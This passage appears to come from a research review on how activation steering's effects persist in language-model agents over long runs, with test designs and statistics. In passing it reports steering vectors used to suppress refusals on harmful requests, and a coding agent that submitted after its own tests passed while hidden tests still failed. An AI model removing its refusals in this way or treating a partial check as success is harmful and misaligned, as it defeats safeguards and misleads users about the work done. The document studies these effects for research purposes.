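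On DeepSWE, agents always inspected the inherited changes but tended to accept them as the outline of the solution. No agent discarded the changes and started again. When a correct solution required changing files that the earlier agent had not changed, agents edited such files in 41% to 48% of clean runs but in only 7% to 15% of runs with inherited work. One agent inspected the changes, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted after 43 steps without editing anything, although eleven hidden tests still failed.

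These losses come from inherited errors, not steering. The researchers also selected work that looked finished but wasn't, which is probably harder to repair than an obvious break. Still, if steering left such an error in the files, turning steering off would not fix it, and a fresh conversation might not help the agent notice it.

### Correct patches that agents later destroyed

Agents can damage their own good work too. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed SWE-bench Verified runs in which an agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. The agents used seven models, from GPT-5 to Qwen3-8B. In 97 of the runs, the agent made an edit that substantially overlapped with the reference patch, then later overwrote or corrupted that edit. Five of these edits were identical to the reference patch, and another 25 were close to it.

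When the researchers submitted the five identical edits to the benchmark's tests, all five passed. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved version of the code, would therefore have rescued those runs. But the researchers used the reference patch to identify the right version afterwards. Software would have to choose a version during the run without that patch, and a project's existing tests can pass on incomplete work, as the 43-step example shows.

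Again, nobody steered these agents. The share of failures in which nearly correct work was corrupted was about the same in short and long runs, which doesn't fit a simple model where every extra step adds the same risk. But in longer runs, it was more common for agents to edit the right file repeatedly and have none of those edits appear in the final patch.

Restoring a checkpoint also requires noticing the damage in time. In the restart experiments on failed coding runs, failures usually became visible long after the decisive step, so software that kept only the last few checkpoints would often have already deleted the one needed.

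### How timing affects each route

Steering only the first prompt changes fewer cache entries than steering every token the model writes, but those entries can affect the whole run unless the server rebuilds them. On servers that recompute newly written text, steering's changes to the cache entries for that text last only until the next step. After that, only its effects on text and files remain.

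A gate reduces the number of altered entries, and in short replies well-chosen gates also preserved fluency better than steering every token. But a gate's budget doesn't limit harm to the environment in the same way, because one steered token can change which command the agent runs. Written corrections don't change existing activations, but they stay in the context and can disrupt a run that was going well.

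Early steering is riskier than late steering when errors persist in text or files. In the extreme case described earlier, one error spoils every later step. If only steered steps carry the 1% risk, steering all 40 steps gives an expected 7.2 bad steps, compared with 5.6 for steering only the first 20 and 2.0 for steering only the last 20. This is a reason to delay an intervention that has side effects, but waiting also gives the context more time to fill with bad examples. The difference between early and late steering mostly disappears where software can detect and undo errors quickly.

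No published study appears to have measured how side effects of steering build up through any of the three routes in long runs with tools. The closest evidence on the cache comes from mathematics answers of a few thousand tokens. The closest evidence on text comes from the 20-turn conversations, where the effects of text and cache can't be separated, and from experiments that planted errors in the history. The only studies of the environment route used unsteered agents.

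Sui and colleagues steered coding agents through long runs, and the agents solved more tasks than without steering. Any harm that built up was smaller than the benefit as measured by the tasks' tests, but those tests can miss other kinds of damage.

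## Testing whether an effect lasts across many turns

When researchers report that an intervention has a lasting effect, they may mean any of three things. The effect may hold while the intervention continues, as in the steered conversations of up to 20 turns. It may remain after the intervention stops, which is called carry-over. An effect found in chat may also still appear when the same model works as an agent with tools. Each needs its own test. For example, a vector that keeps a model honest for 20 turns might lose its whole effect one turn after the operator removes it.

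Most tests so far cover the first meaning. The evidence on the other two comes from models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and mostly from single answers, two-turn conversations and short agent runs.

### A withdrawal test

A withdrawal test measures carry-over by stopping the intervention partway through a run. Suppose researchers steer a coding agent towards asking for confirmation before risky actions, such as deleting files. At the end of turn 10, they save the conversation, the key-value cache and a snapshot of everything the agent's tools can change. They continue the run from this point in three ways (A, B and C) and compare these with a run on the same task that they never steered (D). The last column contains invented results.

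| Branch | Steering after turn 10 | Cache at turn 10 | Text and files at turn 10 | Risky actions confirmed, turns 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | From the steered run | From the steered run | 80% |
| B | Off | From the steered run | From the steered run | 62% |
| C | Off | Rebuilt from the text without steering | From the steered run | 55% |
| D | Off | From the unsteered run | From the unsteered run | 30% |

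The differences between neighbouring rows divide up the total effect of 50 percentage points:

- A − B = 18 points from ongoing steering
- B − C = 7 points from cached activations
- C − D = 25 points from text and the environment

In this example, an operator who stopped steering after turn 10 would keep 32 of the 50 points. If the server then rebuilt the cache, 25 would remain.

These differences show only where the carry-over was stored at turn 10. In branch B, the altered cache might lead the agent to write a cautious sentence in turn 11, and that text could then influence turn 12. The 7 points include any such later influence.

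The test works only if the researchers control the cache. On a server that discards the stored results for newly written text, much of branch B would turn into branch C without anyone noticing. Rebuilding a cache can also change a model's output slightly because of rounding errors, so the researchers should also rebuild it in some unsteered runs and check that rebuilding makes no difference.

The steered and unsteered agents may also have done different work by turn 10. If one has already deleted the old files, it has fewer risky actions left to confirm. Giving every branch the same new requests in turns 11 to 20 reduces this problem. The researchers could separate the effect of the earlier conversation from that of the changed environment by adding a branch that keeps the altered files but starts a new conversation, much as Li, Liu and colleagues did with unfinished coding work.

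### Tests of the separate parts

No published study appears to have run all four branches. The design above combines parts that researchers have used separately.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of cached activations in *Latent Introspection*. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept, such as love or programming, while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the steering vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept into its earlier activations. The text was the same with and without steering, so the comparison matches B − C. The average probability of "yes" was 39.9% with the altered cache and 0.8% with an ordinary one. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

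These figures come from conversations that included a document on how a model might detect such changes. Without the document, the probabilities were 0.3% and 0.2%. The cache can therefore hold an effect that most questions don't reveal. The altered cache also affected some unrelated answers. It changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, but barely changed answers to easy factual questions. A withdrawal test that tracks only the target behaviour could miss changes like these. In smaller tests, two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters also showed signs of detecting an earlier injection.

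In Vitenko's study of mathematics answers from Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, cached activations had almost no effect, even though steering typically changed the probability of the first token after a steered paragraph break by a factor of about 800. Vitenko steered only one layer at 3% to 5% of tokens, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered 22 layers at every token of the opening exchange. Vitenko also replayed fixed text, so a small change in probability could not lead to different words.

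Pinto tested whether steering only the prompt was enough to change an agent's behaviour. Applying a steering vector throughout the run lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 50 points. When Pinto copied the activations from the steered prompt into an otherwise unsteered run, the rate changed by 2.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. This contrasts with Yap's finding that steering only the prompt made an agent act more on its own. The studies used different models and behaviours, and Pinto's test had only 40 requests.

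In another test, Pinto steered only up to the first tool call and got 88% of the effect of steering throughout. Steering only after the tool's result had no effect. Pinto's software rebuilds the cache from the text at every turn, so the early steering could affect later turns only through what the model had written. But a model probably decides in its first response whether to refuse. If so, the result shows when the model decides, not how long an effect lasts.

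Pinto also tried to measure the effect of reusing the cache, with 7,400 runs that reused it and 7,400 that did not. Pinto did not score the main comparison because the plan required both sets to cover the same requests, and one covered 199 while the other covered 200. The comparison might have shown little anyway, since Pinto notes that keeping a correct cache is equivalent to rebuilding it when the steering never changes. The two differ only when the steering stops, as in branches B and C.

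Researchers can also withdraw a vector within a single pass through the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, while keeping everything the model computed in between. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the intended effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, around layers 18 to 25. The models therefore did not quickly turn the added vector into a change that lasted without it.

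Vitenko's study also includes a good example of branching from identical text. On 387 questions, Qwen3-1.7B reasoned until it had given the same answer four times in a row, and Vitenko then compared several ways of continuing. Accuracy was 13.7 points lower when the settled answer was returned immediately than when the model kept thinking. Steering the model as it kept thinking cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +2.7. Because the branches shared a history, these differences must come from what happened after the split.

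### The half-life of an effect

A half-life is a simple way to summarise how quickly carry-over fades. If a share φ of the effect survives each turn, the effect that remains j turns after the intervention stops is

E<sub>j</sub> = E<sub>0</sub>·φ<sup>j</sup>

and the half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(φ). At φ = 0.8, this is about 3.1 turns. An effect of 40 points would fall to 32 after one turn, to 20 after about three turns and to 4 after ten. At φ = 0.9 the half-life is 6.6 turns, and at φ = 0.95 it is 13.5.

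Eshraghi and colleagues use the same symbol in their linear response model for the share of alignment that survives from one token to the next, so it matters whether a value is per token or per turn. If 99% of an effect survives each token, only about 5% is left after a 300-token reply.

An effect stored as text may not fade this way, because the model can read the same words again at every turn. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) contrasts this with storing a change in activations. Attention recomputes the influence of earlier text for each new question, whereas a stored change is a fixed average of that influence, so it keeps only the part that is the same for every question.

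An effect that depends on text in the agent's context can therefore stay constant for many turns. It can also grow if the agent imitates its own earlier replies, or end suddenly when compaction removes that text.

A better formula for many runs would include a part that fades and a part c that stays:

E<sub>j</sub> = c + a·φ<sup>j</sup>

Suppose c and a are both 20 points and φ is 0.5. The effect starts at 40 points, falls to 25 after two turns and levels off at 20. Researchers who stopped measuring after two turns and assumed simple decay would calculate a half-life of about three turns. They would predict an effect of 4 points after ten turns, but the true effect would be 20. A withdrawal test should therefore continue for several times the estimated half-life and report the effect at every turn.

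Text can also lose influence gradually while it remains in the context. In Xenos and colleagues' 20-turn conversations, the share of replies that followed a written instruction fell from 91% in the first three turns to 71% in the last three. If the share fell by the same proportion each turn, and no reply would have complied without the instruction, the half-life was about 47 turns. But two averages aren't enough to tell whether the decline was that steady.

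Researchers can make the test harder by filling the context with text that opposes the intervention. In *Memory Inception* (2026), the conversation starts with a long history of replies in the opposite style. The researchers then set up their change to the cache once and don't repeat any instructions in the conversation. An AI judge scores the style of every reply across 204 conversations, so the scores would show a gradual return to the old style.

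### Comparing chat and agent use

An effect found in chat may become stronger or weaker when the model works as an agent. Pinto first measured this change by dividing the effect of steering in the agent by its effect in chat at the same strength. For steering that suppresses refusals, this ratio ranged from 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 for Gemma 2 9B. Pinto later concluded that a ratio at one strength can mislead, and now compares dose-response curves, which show the effect across a wide range of strengths.

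Suppose that steering at strength α changes a share 1/(1 + e<sup>−(α−m)</sup>) of replies. The midpoint, m, is the strength that changes half of them. Suppose also that m is 10 in chat and 8 in the agent.

| Strength α | Replies changed in chat | Replies changed in the agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 6.6 |
| 8 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 1.8 |
| 12 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 1.1 |

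The agent always needs 2 units less steering than the chat model for the same effect, but the ratio of their effects can be almost anything from 1 to 7, depending on the steering strength. A study would report a very large increase in the effect at strength 6 and almost none at strength 12.

Real curves can be harder to read because very strong steering often stops working. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Most behaviours peaked at low to moderate strengths and then weakened, while coherence fell steadily as strength increased. A weak effect in an agent could therefore mean that the steering is either too weak or too strong.

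Pinto's new analysis estimates the midpoint separately for chat and agent use, then subtracts the chat value from the agent value. A negative result means the agent needs less steering than chat does. Each setting had 200 requests and at least five steering strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest. The agent used simple tools that always returned the same result. A reply counted as a refusal only if it was also coherent.

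The table shows five of the six combinations of model and goal that passed Pinto's checks. Units of strength differ between models, so only the signs are comparable.

| Model | Goal of steering | Change in midpoint (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | More refusals | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fewer refusals | −15.8 to −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Fewer refusals | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | More refusals | −1.3 to +0.8 |
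| Llama 3.1 8B | More refusals | +0.8 to +1.3 |

Three combinations needed less steering in the agent, the one with Llama needed more, and one showed no clear change. If the analysis leaves out very high strengths, the Llama combination still needs more steering in the agent, but the difference is no longer statistically significant. At those very high strengths, the steering vector separates chat from agent use no better than random vectors do.

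Pinto's data also show that ratios can be similar even when the shifts behind them are opposite. The margins of error for the two ratios overlapped in nine of 80 comparisons between a combination that needed less steering in the agent and the one that needed more.

In all five combinations, moving the chat curve sideways matched the agent curve better than stretching it up or down, but this was clear in only three when the very high strengths were left out. The two curves also differ somewhat in shape, so neither the change in midpoint nor any other single number fully describes the difference between them.

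Several of Pinto's predictions failed. The original study predicted that steering would suppress refusals more strongly in agents that already refused less than the chat model. Yi-1.5-9B refused far less as an agent, but steering had a weaker effect on the agent. In the new analysis, Pinto tried to use measurements made before the model generated any text to predict the change in midpoint. For the four models used to develop it, the forecast explained 99.9% of the variation under one choice of scale, but under other reasonable choices it did worse than guessing the average. Pinto then recorded a prediction for a new model family before testing it, and it failed both tests set in advance. An operator therefore can't yet calculate the right steering strength for an agent from a chat test, and has to measure it in the agent.

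The chat prompt in this comparison contained an instruction that encouraged compliance and the agent prompt did not, which may explain part of the shift. Many runs may also have been short, and Pinto did not record exactly how many turns each one took. The results therefore concern the switch from chat to an agent's format and can't show whether an effect lasts through 40 steps.

### Controls for long runs

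Any large enough steering vector can change a model's behaviour, so researchers should also test several random vectors of the same length as the intended one. Vitenko's three random vectors made answers to easy mathematics problems up to 19% longer, while the intended vector made them 43% shorter. Pinto used at least five random vectors per combination but did not subtract their effect from the main estimates. Subtracting it left the sign and statistical significance unchanged in five of the eight combinations tested. In a long run, the random vectors should stay on for as long as the intended vector, because their side effects may also build up.

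Two interventions that steer the same share of an agent's tokens can steer different numbers of tokens, because an intervention can change the length of the run. A 20% budget covers 2,400 tokens if the agent writes 12,000, but only 1,200 if it finishes after 6,000. Studies should report both the share and the number of tokens steered.

Incoherent text can distort a result, as it did in one of the combinations that Pinto excluded. At a strength of 43, none of the 200 chat replies from OLMo-2-7B were coherent, and only two of the agent's were. The software dropped this strength from the chat curve but kept it in the agent curve. It also gave the agent's result the greatest weight, because it could not calculate the uncertainty and used a very small value instead. Researchers can avoid this by fitting both curves to the same strengths and setting a minimum number of coherent replies.

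**Unsteered baselines.** If repetition rises from 5% to 20% with steering and from 5% to 12% without it, steering added 8 points, not 15. This comparison requires unsteered runs as long as the steered ones.

A thorough study would use both replayed user messages and simulated users. Replaying the messages is better for isolating the cache's effect because it removes one source of differences between branches B and C. Simulated users, as in the self-play conversations about honesty and compassion, add random variation but give a more realistic estimate of the total effect, A − D.

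Some tasks are much harder than others, so comparing branches on the same task removes a lot of noise. If run scores have standard deviation σ in both branches and correlation ρ between them, the variance of the difference between paired scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs needed compared with unpaired runs. Using the same random seed has limited benefit because the runs diverge as soon as one token differs.

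### Counting runs instead of turns

Replies from the same run resemble each other, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. A standard correction divides the number of replies by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ<sub>run</sub>

where m is the number of replies per run and ρ<sub>run</sub> is the correlation between replies from the same run. Suppose a study has 30 runs of 20 turns and this correlation is 0.3. The divisor is 6.7, so the 600 replies contain about as much information as 90 independent ones. Treating all 600 as independent would make the margin of error 2.6 times too small. It is simpler to calculate one score per run and analyse those scores. If several runs use the same task, the task should be the unit.

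A claim about models in general needs many models, no matter how many runs each one has. There are 24 ways to rank four models, so even a measure that ranked them perfectly would give a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The invented withdrawal test can also show how many runs such a study would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs should be roughly

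n = 7.84·s<sup>2</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup>

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Suppose run scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.5 between branches, so s is also 25. Detecting the 18 points from ongoing steering would take about 16 tasks. Detecting the 7 points from the cache would take 100, or 200 per branch without pairing. Detecting a cache effect half that size would take 400. A small study could therefore easily conclude that the cache has no effect simply because it had too few runs to find one.

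Measuring final success requires a larger sample because each task gives only a yes or a no. Suppose an intervention causes recoveries on 12% of tasks and disruptions on 7%, for a net gain of 5 percentage points. The variance of the paired difference is 0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.1875. The same formula then gives 7.84 × 0.1875/0.05<sup>2</sup>, or about 590 tasks, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains. Running each task several times would reduce the number of tasks needed.

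### What a study should report

- The models, the length of the runs in turns, steps and tokens, and how many runs ended early.
- Which tokens the researchers steered, at what strength and how many in total, including tool results.
- Whether the server kept, discarded or rebuilt the cache, both during the intervention and after it stopped.
- The effect at every turn during and after the intervention, alongside unsteered runs of the same length.
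- Results at several strengths in both chat and agent use, with the share of coherent replies at each.
- Results for several random vectors of the same length, applied for the whole intervention.
- Whether the user's messages came from a replay or a simulation, and how the researchers restored the environment between branches.
- Recoveries and disruptions as separate numbers, as well as the net change.
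- The number of independent tasks and runs, with margins of error calculated from these and not from turns.
- Any predictions and exclusion rules set in advance, including the predictions that failed.
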